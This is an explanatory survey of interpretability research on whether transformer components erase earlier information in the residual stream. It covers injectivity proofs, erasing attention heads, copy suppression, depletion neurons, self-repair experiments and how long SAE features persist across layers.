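In one sense, a transformer probably never loses information about its prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never lead to the same final vector at the last token. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs.

The theorem covers decoder-only language models with a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum prompt length. It assumes that the components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that includes GELU and softmax but not ReLU. It also assumes that training starts from weights drawn from a continuous distribution and takes a finite number of gradient steps, each with a step size between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, injectivity holds with probability one.

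The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' final vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw has no chance of landing on. It isn't zero everywhere, because Nikolaou and colleagues can construct weights that separate the two prompts. So random initial weights give the prompts different vectors. They also show that gradient steps can't concentrate a continuous distribution of weights on a set of measure zero. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the result holds for all of them together.

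They then compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six models and found no two that coincided. They also used an algorithm called SIPIT to reconstruct 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small. SIPIT recovers one token at a time by running the model on candidates until the state matches, and it requires the states at every position, not only the last.

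This is consistent with the algebra of erasure. The matrix $I - uu^\top$, which describes the stream after a perfect cancellation, sends $(2, 1)$ and $(5, 1)$ to the same vector when $u = (1, 0)$. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that transformers are invertible only on a restricted set of inputs, not as functions of arbitrary vectors. Real prompts never fill the whole space, and two that differ along $u$ usually differ in other directions as well. Trained weights also almost never produce a perfect cancellation. If a head attends to its own token with a weight of 0.999, values of 2 and 5 leave 0.002 and 0.005 behind, and injectivity only requires that these remainders differ.

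A component that reads by dot product can't use that difference. With 100 other active variables at random directions in a stream of width 4,096, the typical interference was 0.16, about fifty times the difference of 0.003. Rounding may also remove the difference. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values between 2 and 4 are about 0.016 apart, so adding 0.003 to a coordinate that holds 2.5 leaves it at 2.5.

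Experiments on rounding have given mixed results. Von Strauss (*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, 2025) found no coinciding vectors in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with 8-bit activations, but found a few with 4-bit activations, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none with 4-bit weights, which is a milder test because the activations keep more precision. Von Strauss also notes that the proof that training preserves injectivity does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates, both of which are common in training.

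Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe (a classifier trained on hidden states) fails, the cause isn't missing information. That follows from the theorem, but it also means that the presence of information is a poor test of whether a model still stores a variable. If the final vector identifies the prompt, it also determines everything that can be computed from the prompt, including whether its number of letters is prime. Every such variable would therefore count as permanently stored, even if the model never computed it.

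"Erased" therefore has to mean something weaker than "lost". A value is erased when it is gone by one of the criteria for a variable's lifetime (presence, readability and causal effect). The crude eraser shows that, even in two dimensions, a value can be no longer present but still readable. It leaves exactly zero along $u$, but if the second variable is always twice the first, anyone who reads the second can halve it to recover the first.

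## Do attention heads in trained models erase earlier outputs?

Attention heads in at least one small model erase earlier outputs. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024) found six heads that together remove most of what an earlier head writes, and showed that the removal depends on their reading that output. An earlier version with the same title, by Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023), includes some details that the published one omits. It is less clear whether the removed vector carries information, whether removing it frees room in the residual stream, and whether heads in larger models do the same.

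### Six heads against one

The model, GELU-4L, has a width of 512 and four layers with eight attention heads each. It was trained on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. Layers and heads are numbered from 0, so L0H2 is the third head of the first layer.

To follow a component's output through the model, Janiak and colleagues defined the projection ratio

$$PR(a, b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{|b|^2},$$

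where $b$ is the output and $a$ is the stream at some later point. The ratio is 1 if $b$ is still fully present and nothing else overlaps with it, and 0 if the stream is perpendicular to $b$. If $a$ is the output of another component instead, a negative ratio gives the fraction of $b$ that this component removes. These fractions add up across components.

The ratio measures how much of an earlier output is present in the stream, but overlapping variables distort it. In the two-dimensional example from the discussion of overlap, the stream is $2u + v$ and the eraser has to remove $b = 2u$. The ratio starts at 1.3. The clean eraser, which leaves $v$ intact, lowers it to 0.3, while the crude one, which damages $v$, lowers it to 0. A ratio near 0 therefore doesn't show that the eraser left other variables intact. Dao and colleagues add that the information may have moved to another subspace.

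Janiak and colleagues ran the model on 300 random samples of its training data. The ratio for L0H2's output stayed close to 1 from when the head wrote it to the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after layer 2's attention heads. Six of the eight heads in that layer, L2H2 to L2H7, consistently subtracted from L0H2's output, together removing a median of 90.7% of it. The quartiles were 70.0% and 112.8%, so in a quarter of cases the six heads subtracted at least 12.8% more than L0H2 had written.

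Heads that always write the same vector could produce a negative ratio by coincidence. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the stream that the erasing heads use to compute their values, and left it in place for everything else. The ratio after layer 2's attention rose from 0.12 to 0.91, and the median for each of the six heads moved close to zero. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on the heads receiving L0H2's output through their values. In the altered run the ratio still fell after layer 2, which suggests that later components also contribute to the erasure.

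This is much stronger evidence of erasure than a negative cosine between a layer's output and the stream, because it identifies a writer and its erasers and shows that the erasers respond to what the writer wrote. But it doesn't show how common erasure is. The researchers measured every head and MLP layer in the model and reported L0H2 because it gave the most interesting results.

Dao and colleagues' definition of erasure also requires other components to use the output before it is removed, but their experiments test only the writing and the removal. They say that the function of L0H2 is not totally clear, although it resembles a head that carries information about position. If no component uses L0H2's output before layer 2, the output that the six heads remove was never a stored variable.

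### How erasure misleads direct logit attribution

The paper's title refers to direct logit attribution, a method for working out which components are responsible for a prediction. Because the final stream is a sum of outputs, each logit splits into one term per component. Suppose the model has to choose between tokens $A$ and $B$, with unembedding vectors $w_A$ and $w_B$. A component with output $c$ then gets the credit

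$$\frac{(w_A - w_B)\cdot c}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation that the final normalisation divides by. Together with the terms for the embeddings and any fixed offsets, these credits add up exactly to the difference between the two logits.

The method is still in use. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) further splits each head's credit by the token the head reads from. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses each head's direct contribution to the answer's logit to find the heads that fetch information from earlier in the prompt.

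Erasure leaves the total correct but makes the individual credits misleading. If an early head gets a credit of +3 for $A$ over $B$ and later heads remove nine tenths of its output, those later heads get a combined credit of −2.7. The early head then appears to push the prediction strongly towards $A$ and the later heads strongly away from it, although their net effect is only +0.3.

Janiak and colleagues checked this on 30 samples by comparing credits for the model's top two predictions at every position, which gave roughly 30,000 data points. For the six erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that changed when they set L0H2's output to zero. The credits of L0H2 and its erasers had a correlation of −0.70 and a best-fit slope of −0.61, so on average the erasers cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution. Dao and colleagues had also tried the heads' complete outputs,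 where the correlation was only −0.16. They suggest that the heads also do a lot that is unrelated to erasure.

If the heads wrote an exact negative copy of 90.7% of L0H2's output, the slope would be −0.907, but it is only −0.61. Part of the gap arises because the slope measures only the removal that depends on L0H2. The rest probably arises because the erasers' outputs also have components perpendicular to L0H2's output, which affect the dot products with the unembedding vectors but not the projection ratio.

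The "adversarial example" is a set of four prompts. The researchers looked for tokens whose unembedding vectors consistently align with L0H2's output, and chose " bottom", " State", " Church" and the double underscore that begins some Python method names. For each token they wrote a prompt that made it the model's top prediction, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" for " bottom". Direct logit attribution assigned L0H2 a substantial contribution on all four prompts.

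They then replaced L0H2's input with 300 unrelated texts of the same length. If L0H2's credit had depended on the cupboard sentence, it would have disappeared, but it hardly changed. The same replacement severely affected the four other heads with the highest credit on these prompts. L0H2 evidently promotes " bottom" over " top" whatever the text is about, and the six heads in layer 2 then remove most of that effect.

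Janiak and colleagues recommend testing across prompts with different correct answers, so that spurious credits can average out, and combining the method with interventions on the model. Their warning matters most for early components, because few components after a last-layer head could erase its output.

### Is the erased vector just a constant?

L0H2's attribution stays the same across 300 unrelated texts, which helps the argument about attribution but weakens the argument about memory. It implies that the head's output is nearly the same along the directions tested, so much of what the six heads remove could be a fixed vector, which carries no information about the prompt. Janiak and colleagues don't draw this inference, and a few directions in a 512-dimensional stream can't establish it.

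Alternatively, L0H2's output might carry information that depends on position. The replacement texts were the same length as the originals, so L0H2 always wrote at the same position. Dao and colleagues believe that most of the variation in the erasure comes from position rather than from the prompt. If early layers use this information and layer 2 then removes it, the model would really be erasing a variable.

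The projection ratio can't tell these cases apart. Write L0H2's output as $b = m + \delta$, where $m$ is its average and $\delta$ is the part that varies, and assume that the two are perpendicular. If the erasing heads remove the average completely and leave the varying part alone, their projection ratio is

$$-\frac{|m|^2}{|m|^2 + |\delta|^2}.$$

When $\delta$ is a third as long as $m$, this equals −0.90, almost exactly the median that Janiak and colleagues measured. So six heads could produce the reported figure without erasing any information.

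A constant vector is also much easier for attention heads to cancel. A head that attends to several tokens subtracts a weighted average of what they hold, and if they all hold the same vector, the average is that vector. The six heads could then cancel it whichever tokens they attend to for their other functions. Janiak and colleagues don't report where these heads attend. If they mostly attend to tokens other than the current one, the 90.7% removal would be hard to explain unless L0H2's output is similar across tokens.

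Cutting the path from L0H2 to the erasers doesn't settle the question either, because it removes $m$ and $\delta$ together. A better control would subtract the mean output, then measure how much of the remainder the heads remove. Subtracting the average over all texts and positions would test whether the heads erase anything that varies, while subtracting a separate average for each position would test whether they erase anything that depends on the text.

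Another option is to repeat the path experiment with L0H2's output replaced by its mean instead of by zero. If the erasure continued almost unchanged, the heads would mainly be responding to the constant. *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) notes that researchers have no agreed practice here, with some replacing a component's output with zero, some replacing it with its mean and some adding noise to it. Neither version of the GELU-4L paper reports a control with the mean, and nobody appears to have published one since.

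Removing a constant could still help the model. *Understanding Counterbalancing Subtractions*, a forum post based on experiments with GPT-2 models, notes that the average activation in the residual stream is large at every layer. A constant takes up little room, because it occupies only one direction and the components that read the stream can compensate for it with a bias. But it weakens every other reading, by about 30% if it is perpendicular to the rest of the stream and equally long. Erasing it would therefore restore the strength of those readings rather than free a place for a new variable.

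Something similar happens on a larger scale in GPT-2. According to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, the residual-stream vector at the first token grows sharply in length in layer 2 of GPT-2 Small, layer 3 of GPT-2 Medium and layers 7 to 13 of GPT-2 XL, then shrinks back towards its original length in the final layers. Later components must therefore cancel most of the added vector. That vector is the same in all texts that begin with the same token, so it carries no information about the rest of the text. The post doesn't trace which components cancel it.

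### Evidence from larger models

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication in a larger model that identifies both the head that writes an output and the heads that erase it. Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one model, and they say that further research has to establish whether the result generalises.

The negative cosines in Llama 3.1 70B describe only whole layers, but Csordás and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the GELU-4L path experiment. They removed one layer's output from the input of each later layer and measured how much the later layer's output changed. This shows which later layers respond to which earlier ones, but a large change can mean that the later layer either uses the earlier output or erases it. Checking whether the change points in the opposite direction to the earlier layer's output would help distinguish these cases. *What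 Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applies the cosine measure to more models, also without testing whether negative values reflect erasure.

Opposing writes are common in trained models. Oskin (*Through the Looking Glass*, 2026) added up the direct contributions to the predicted token's logit in 18 models. The contributions against the prediction were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour, and twenty times as large in his main model, which has the architecture of GPT-2 small. He attributes the opposing contributions to the model keeping its residual stream organised, which would fit widespread erasure. But two components can push in opposite directions without either reading the other's output, and these totals don't distinguish this from erasure.

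Oskin also reports that the bottom two layers of his main model erase the input token and store it in directions away from the token's own. McDougall, Conmy and their co-authors found a compatible result in GPT-2 small. When they deleted the token embedding from the stream just after the first MLP layer, the average loss (the model's prediction error) fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. The later layers evidently don't need the original embedding, because the first MLP layer has already written its own version of the token. Since the loss fell so little, the leftover embedding probably does little harm, although later components may already be removing part of it.

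*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports a similar result for attention in small sorting models. Deleting the first attention layer's output as soon as the first MLP layer had read it left at least 98.5% of predictions unchanged in all 17 models that sort in two stages. So that output is dead from then on, and the models work equally well whether or not it is deleted. This tells us little about whether the models erase it themselves, because deleting a dead value wouldn't change the predictions either way.

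### Heads that correct a prediction

Heads can also write negatives for reasons other than freeing space in the residual stream. The best-studied example is L10H7, a head in the 12-layer GPT-2 small. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Copy Suppression* that it mainly lowers the probability of words that earlier layers are about to copy from the text.

Their example is the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier components predict "love" as the next word because it has just appeared. L10H7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" in the text and writes a vector that lowers the logit for "love". This makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

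McDougall and colleagues tested the mechanism on the head's weights and then on real text. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated what L10H7 would write if it attended only to that token. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the stream contained only the prediction of one token. For 95.72% of tokens, it would attend most strongly to the predicted token.

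To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything else it does. They kept its attention only to the 5% of tokens in the text that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each of these kept only the part of the output that lowers that token's logit. This reduced version preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions, or 45% when measured by the absolute change in loss.

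The explanation also doesn't fully account for where the head attends. When McDougall and colleagues computed the attention to each token using only the part of the stream that predicts it, they recovered just 25% of the effect. The head evidently also uses other information about the prediction, and they don't know what it is.

Unlike the GELU-4L result, this one has some support in other models and tasks. The attention test singled out two of the three most negative heads in GPT-2 Medium, and McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) examined GPT-2 small on prompts where a false statement contradicts a fact the model learned in training. L10H7 and another negative head, L11H10, produced almost 70% of the total negative contribution by lowering the logit of the false answer in the prompt.

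McDougall and colleagues don't claim to know why such heads form, but they offer three theories. The heads may reduce overconfidence, correct naive copying, or stop models that use one matrix for embedding and unembedding from repeating the current token. The researchers found that removing L10H7's direct effect changes GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident, which supports the first theory. All three theories concern the quality of the output, and none requires the residual stream to be short of space.

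Some negative writes don't correct an earlier guess. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a model of Sudoku-style grids that finds the answer by ruling out digits. Some of its heads lower a digit's logit when that digit already appears in the same row, column or box.

### Telling correction from clean-up

The six heads in GELU-4L read L0H2's output through their values, which determine what a head writes, and cutting that path nearly stops them from opposing it. L10H7 instead detects a prediction mainly through its query, which determines where it attends, and what it writes comes from the earlier occurrence of the word. Removing the prediction from L10H7's query should therefore stop most of the suppression, while removing it from the values at the current token should change little.

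This rules out copy suppression as an explanation of the GELU-4L result, but the six heads could still be protecting the output. Without them, L0H2 would push the model towards " bottom" and " Church" in every text. Removing that bias would be useful even if the stream had unlimited room. Dao and colleagues suggested that the heads might clear the direction because the unembedding reads it or because later components write something new there. They left it to future work to determine which happens.

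An experiment could separate the two purposes by cutting the path from L0H2 to the six heads, so that L0H2's output stays in the stream, and then subtracting whatever remains of it just before the unembedding. The later layers would then read the uncleared stream, but the final output would be free of the bias. If the model predicted as well as usual, the erasure would matter only for the final output. If it predicted worse, the later layers would depend on the erasure, either because the vector interferes with what they read or because it increases the stream's norm. The experiment would not show whether the six heads also write something in the vector's place.

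In a related test, McDougall and colleagues separately disabled L10H7's direct path to the logits and its indirect paths through later components. Most of the head's effect on the loss went through the direct path, as we should expect from a head that corrects predictions. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for the six heads in GELU-4L.

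## Do MLP neurons in trained models erase what they read?

Some MLP neurons in trained models write in roughly the opposite direction to the one they read, and some of these write less strongly when researchers remove the earlier output they oppose. But in recent models these neurons are most common in late layers, where freeing capacity has little benefit, so they may be refining the prediction instead. Erasure in early layers would be better evidence that models manage residual-stream capacity, but the results there are harder to interpret.

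### Sorting neurons by their weights

Many recent models, including OLMo, Llama and Gemma, use gated neurons, which read the stream along two directions instead of one. A gated neuron has a gate vector $g$, an input vector $r$ and an output vector $w$. When it reads the normalised stream $x$, it adds

$$\text{Swish}(g\cdot x)\,(r\cdot x)\,w.$$

Swish is the function $z/(1+e^{-z})$. It behaves much like ReLU, except that moderately negative inputs give small negative outputs, down to about −0.28.

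Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, computed the cosines between these three vectors for every MLP neuron in 12 models. They treated a cosine between −0.5 and 0.5 as zero, which gives six classes of neuron. The sign of the gate cosine doesn't matter, because flipping the signs of both $r$ and $w$ leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged.

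| Class | Cosine of output and input vectors | Cosine of output and gate vectors | Neurons in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | positive | non-zero | 260 |
| Depletion | negative | non-zero | 847 |
| Conditional enrichment | positive | zero | 122,347 |
| Conditional depletion | negative | zero | 12,483 |
| Proportional change | zero | non-zero | 23,942 |
| Orthogonal output | zero | zero | 192,377 |

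(The counts include variants that Gerstner and Schütze list separately as "atypical".)

An enrichment neuron typically adds more of what it detects, and a depletion neuron removes some of it. In the two conditional classes, the gate reads a separate direction that determines whether the neuron acts. The depletion classes make up 3.8% of OLMo-7B's neurons, and the enrichment classes make up 34.8%. Conditional enrichment neurons dominate the early-middle layers of all 12 models. Depletion neurons appear mostly in the last few layers. In models with many conditional depletion neurons, those neurons appear mostly in the middle-to-late layers.

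Conditional depletion seems the class best suited to erasing a variable. If the stream holds a value $t$ along $r$, a conditional depletion neuron subtracts the same fraction of $t$ whether $t$ is positive or negative. Two ReLU neurons would be needed to do the same. A depletion neuron whose three vectors lie on one line multiplies two readings of $t$, so it subtracts an amount proportional to $t^2$. If we treat Swish as a ReLU, a depletion neuron of this kind whose weights clear a stored 2 exactly removes only half of a stored 1 and turns a stored 4 into −4.

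However, the cutoff is lenient. A neuron with a cosine of −0.5 that removes 1 unit along its input vector also writes 1.7 units in other directions. Many of the 12,483 conditional depletion neurons may therefore mainly write something new.

### A depletion neuron that sometimes enriches

Neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B (31.9634) belongs to the depletion class, but in some contexts it strengthens what it reads. Its output vector points away from the word "again", so adding it makes "again" less likely and subtracting it makes "again" more likely. The gate vector points roughly the same way as the output vector (cosine 0.72), and the input vector points the opposite way (cosine −0.85).

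If the stream points away from "again", the gate reading is positive and the input reading is negative. Their product is negative, so the neuron subtracts its output vector. This moves the stream back towards "again", consistent with the name "depletion".

Now suppose "again" is weakly present, as it is after the word "once". The input reading is positive, say 2, and the gate reading is slightly negative, say −1. A ReLU gate would set the neuron's activation to zero, but Swish(−1) is about −0.27, so the activation is about −0.54. The neuron therefore subtracts about half of its output vector from the stream, which strengthens the "again" already there.

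The neuron pushes "again" down only when both readings are positive, which means that the stream holds signals both for and against the word. This can happen because the gate and input vectors aren't exactly opposite. Gerstner and Schütze found that it often happens on punctuation before words such as "meanwhile" or "instead", and suggest that the neuron keeps the similar word "again" out of the prediction.

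Gerstner and Schütze connect late depletion with the stage that Lad and colleagues call residual sharpening, in which a model removes attributes it doesn't need for predicting the next token. The neurons' effects on the vocabulary fit this interpretation. Of the 243 typical depletion neurons in OLMo-7B, 124 (51%) clearly promote one set of tokens or split the vocabulary into promoted and suppressed parts, compared with under 1% of all neurons. But they chose their case studies for being easy to interpret, and left experiments that remove the neurons to later work.

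### Removal in the early layers of older models

A neuron in the last layer can't free room for a new variable, because only the unembedding reads the stream after it. A neuron that erases information in an early layer could benefit dozens of later layers. The best-known examples of neurons that erase information come from older models without gated MLPs.

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied the OPT models, which have ReLU neurons and range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They counted a neuron as a token detector if it responded to only one to five tokens, fired at least 95% of the time when one of them appeared, and fired on other tokens in at most 5% of its activations. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 such detectors, which together cover over 10,000 tokens. The detectors are in the first half of the network, and those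 in each layer mostly respond to tokens that earlier layers don't cover.

For more than 80% of these detectors, the output vector points away from the tokens that trigger them. One neuron in layer 5 fires on "weather" and its variants, promotes continuations such as "patterns" and "conditions", and suppresses "weather". Voita and colleagues concluded that the model explicitly removes the current token's identity, rather than later writes simply obscuring it.

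This removal happens early, but it may still help predict the next word. Voita and colleagues measured suppression with the unembedding, so their result shows that the neuron makes "weather" less likely as the next word. Words rarely occur twice in a row, so lowering that logit is useful regardless of how much room the stream has. A test of erasure would check whether the token's identity becomes harder to read in the following layers, and whether it stays readable when the detectors are switched off.

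*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) also reports many neurons that respond to a single token, mostly in the first two layers. It suggests that the model uses them as an extended embedding with a higher capacity. The finding supports the existence of detectors, but their suggested role is to add information.

A second finding from the same work fits erasure better. In GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M, almost every neuron that fires very often has input and output vectors pointing in nearly opposite directions. These neurons are mostly in the first quarter of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues listed this pattern among results they didn't fully understand, along with the fact that the cosines between neurons' input and output vectors stay roughly between −0.8 and 0.8.

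A neuron that fires on almost every token behaves nearly linearly, since GELU barely changes large positive inputs. It therefore shrinks the stream along one direction in almost any text. This would suit removing something that is always present, such as position or a constant vector, but removing a constant frees little room. The limit on the cosine also means that such a neuron always writes in another direction as it erases. At a cosine of −0.8, it writes 0.75 units there for every unit it removes.

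Gerstner and Schütze later found that gated neurons, too, rarely have a cosine close to −1 or 1. But depletion occurs in late layers in the gated models, whereas it occurs in early layers in GPT-2. Nobody appears to have explained the link with firing frequency.

### Layers that reverse the previous layer

The strongest evidence for removal in the earlier layers of recent models concerns whole layers rather than individual neurons. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared layer outputs on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, adjacent layers wrote partly opposing vectors (average cosine about −0.2), mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. MLP outputs opposed both the previous MLP's output and the attention output just before them, so the MLPs seem to do most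 of the reversing.

To test whether each layer responds to the one before, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the previous layer's output up or down in the next layer's input. The next layer's opposition to that output grew and shrank roughly in proportion. When they removed the output altogether, some layers wrote in its direction, as if replacing it.

They also calculated how the next layer responds to a small change along different directions. A response of −1 means that the layer cancels the change completely. For the fifty directions that made up the largest part of the previous layer's output, the responses clustered around −1 and 0.5, so the next layer cancels changes along some directions and reinforces them along others. This partly answers the doubt that the erasing heads in GELU-4L might only cancel a constant, because a layer with a response of −1 would also cancel a varying value.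 However, the fifty directions account for only a little over 15% of the variance in the previous layer's output.

These results seem to conflict with the weights, since enrichment dominates many of the same layers in several of the same model families. But neurons can erase together even if none has a negative cosine. Suppose a stream has two coordinates $(p, q)$, with no activation functions or normalisation. One neuron reads $p+q$ and writes half of that along $(-1, 1)$. Another reads $p-q$ and writes half of that along $(-1, -1)$. Both have a cosine of zero. Their outputs sum to $(-p, q)$, and adding this to the stream clears the first coordinate and doubles the second. Counting depletion neurons can therefore miss a lot of erasure.

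Patrawala and colleagues doubt that the purpose of erasure is to free capacity, because a model could do that after several layers had used the information. They propose instead that one layer writes several candidate features and the next erases those that don't fit the context. For the token "202" in "1,808,202", the candidates might be hundreds, thousands and millions. They didn't test this explanation.

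Immediate reversal doesn't rule out memory management, since a value that only one layer needs should be erased as soon as that layer has read it. A comparison between models is harder to reconcile with memory management. Llama 3.1 8B, with a width of 4,096, shows the pattern, but GPT-2, whose largest version has a width of 1,600, doesn't. If limited width caused the reversals, we might expect more of them in the narrower model. However, the two models differ in many other ways, and Patrawala and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 lacks the pattern because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

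### What happens when the writer disappears

Evidence that late MLPs respond to particular earlier components comes from experiments on self-repair, in which later components compensate for one that researchers remove. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how much each layer of a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family directly contributed to the logit of the model's top prediction on 1,209 factual prompts.

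Late MLPs often lowered that logit, but they lowered it less when McGrath and colleagues replaced an attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. The researchers suggested that the MLPs might have an "erasure/memory-management role". Sometimes a later attention layer also took over from the one whose output was replaced, which they called the Hydra effect.

In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. For attention layer 23, almost all of the response came from the MLPs, and a straight-line fit to the size of the lost contribution explained 92% of the variance in the response.

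In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended this to single heads and ordinary text. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this loss of the subtraction anti-erasure.

The repair was often concentrated in a few neurons. In Llama-7B, a head just before the final MLP layer was removed, and repair was measured on the tokens where that head had contributed most. In over 40% of these cases, a single neuron out of the layer's 11,008 made up for at least 10% of the head's contribution. In Pythia-160M, the neuron that compensated most usually lowered the correct logit in the intact model, and lowered it less once the head was gone. The neurons varied between prompts, and none was among the ten that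 compensated most in more than 16% of cases. The amount of repair also varied, from almost nothing to more than what was lost by removing the head.

Part of the compensation for a removed head involves no neurons. Removing a head usually shortens the residual-stream vector, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and every other contribution grows. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10 and the head contributed 0.5 of it. If the other contributions grow by 2% when the head is removed, the logit falls by only 0.31. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

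### Erasure or calibration?

In the MLP response, a later component subtracts less when an identified writer is removed. This looks like erasure, but a component that only reduces the model's confidence would respond the same way.

Suppose an attention layer contributes 2 to the top token's logit and everything else contributes 1. A component that erases 30% of the attention layer's output subtracts 0.6 from the logit, and subtracts nothing once that layer is removed. A component that calibrates the prediction by taking 30% off the total, whatever its source, subtracts 0.9 before the layer is removed and 0.3 after. The subtraction shrinks by 0.6 in both cases, so the size of the change doesn't distinguish erasure from calibration. McGrath and colleagues left open whether the erasing components recalibrate the prediction.

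One way to distinguish calibration from erasure is to add the same amount to the logit from an unrelated source. A component that calibrates the logit should counteract the addition, while one that erases a particular layer's output should not. Another way is to check whether the model also removes the parts of the output that don't affect the logit, as it should if it is clearing space. Both self-repair studies measured only the effect on a token's logit, which depends on a single direction of the stream.

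Other observations favour calibration. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons suppressing particular sets of tokens become much more common in the final layers of GPT-2 medium, and saw largely the same pattern in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. These neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress, as we would expect if they temper a plausible guess. They also act so late that few layers remain to use any space they free.

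*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) suggests that the opposition is part of the model's normal operation. The researchers had four instruction-tuned models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons gradually instead of deleting it, and measured 81 later units, including individual MLP neurons. The contributions of 68 units changed in proportion to the signal, and 52 of these opposed it. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked.

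These neurons already oppose the signal in the intact model, so they don't switch on to repair damage. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes a similar release of copy suppression in Pythia-410M as retrieval heads are removed, although *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds that some self-repair comes from backups that are dormant in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues selected units that write words related to truth or falsity, so the 52 are weak evidence of how common such opposition is elsewhere in the stream. Of the four opposing neurons they describe in most detail, the ones in Mistral and Qwen are in the last layer, so neither can be making room for a variable written later.

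## How long do stored variables last across layers?

Published estimates of how long a variable lasts in the residual stream range from one or two layers to nearly the whole depth of a model. Much of this spread comes from the methods, because studies use different criteria for whether a variable is still present. The relevant lifetime for capacity is how long a variable stays in the stream after its last use, since erasing it then could free space for other variables.

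### One variable, three lifetimes

Take a 24-layer model and ignore normalisation. Layer 3 writes the number 3 along a direction $u$. Layer 8 reads it, doubles it and writes 6 along a perpendicular direction $v$, which the unembedding reads at the end. Nothing else uses the original number, and layer 15 erases it.

The written vector is present from layer 3 to layer 15, so its lifetime by presence is 12 layers. Its lifetime by causal effect is 5 layers, because deleting the vector after layer 8 doesn't change the output. Its lifetime by readability is 21 layers, because a probe can recover the original number up to layer 24 by halving the value along $v$.

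Between layers 8 and 15, the variable takes up space in the residual stream but isn't used. Finding this interval requires measuring both whether the variable is present and whether it has a causal effect. Whether the 6 can be read from the stream is a poor guide to how much space the variable takes up here, because the 6 would be there anyway.

Deletion can also make a dead variable look live. If layer 15 subtracted 3 every time without reading the value, deleting the 3 at layer 10 would leave −3 in the stream after layer 15, and that −3 could itself cause damage.

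### Matching features between layers

Researchers seldom know in advance which variables a trained model stores, so most studies of persistence use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct each token's residual-stream vector at a given layer as a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Each direction is called a feature, and its weight is the feature's activation on that token.

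Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, used a separate dictionary of 24,576 features for each layer of GPT-2 small. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and counted a feature as passed on if its activation correlated at 0.95 or higher with that of some feature in the next layer. By this test, more than half of the features appear or disappear at each layer, and the share rises to 80% in the later layers.

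If every feature had a 50% chance of a match at each step, only one in 32 would last five steps. Real features vary more than that. For example, a feature for the word "panic" has a counterpart at every layer from 0 to 5, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99.

The result depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 1, almost no features have a counterpart, while at 0.2 many have more than ten each. To choose a value between these, an experimenter looked at pairs of features with descriptions written by GPT-3.5, judged whether the two features meant the same thing, and adjusted the threshold accordingly. This probably pushed the threshold up, because the descriptions are often wrong. For example, two features with a correlation of 0.99 both detect the word "pad", but GPT-3.5 described one as about cushioning and the other as about flat surfaces.

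At lower correlation thresholds, a pair of matched features could be one variable that lasts or two related ones. For example, one sample pair with a correlation of 0.82 consists of a feature for long number sequences and a feature for phone numbers.

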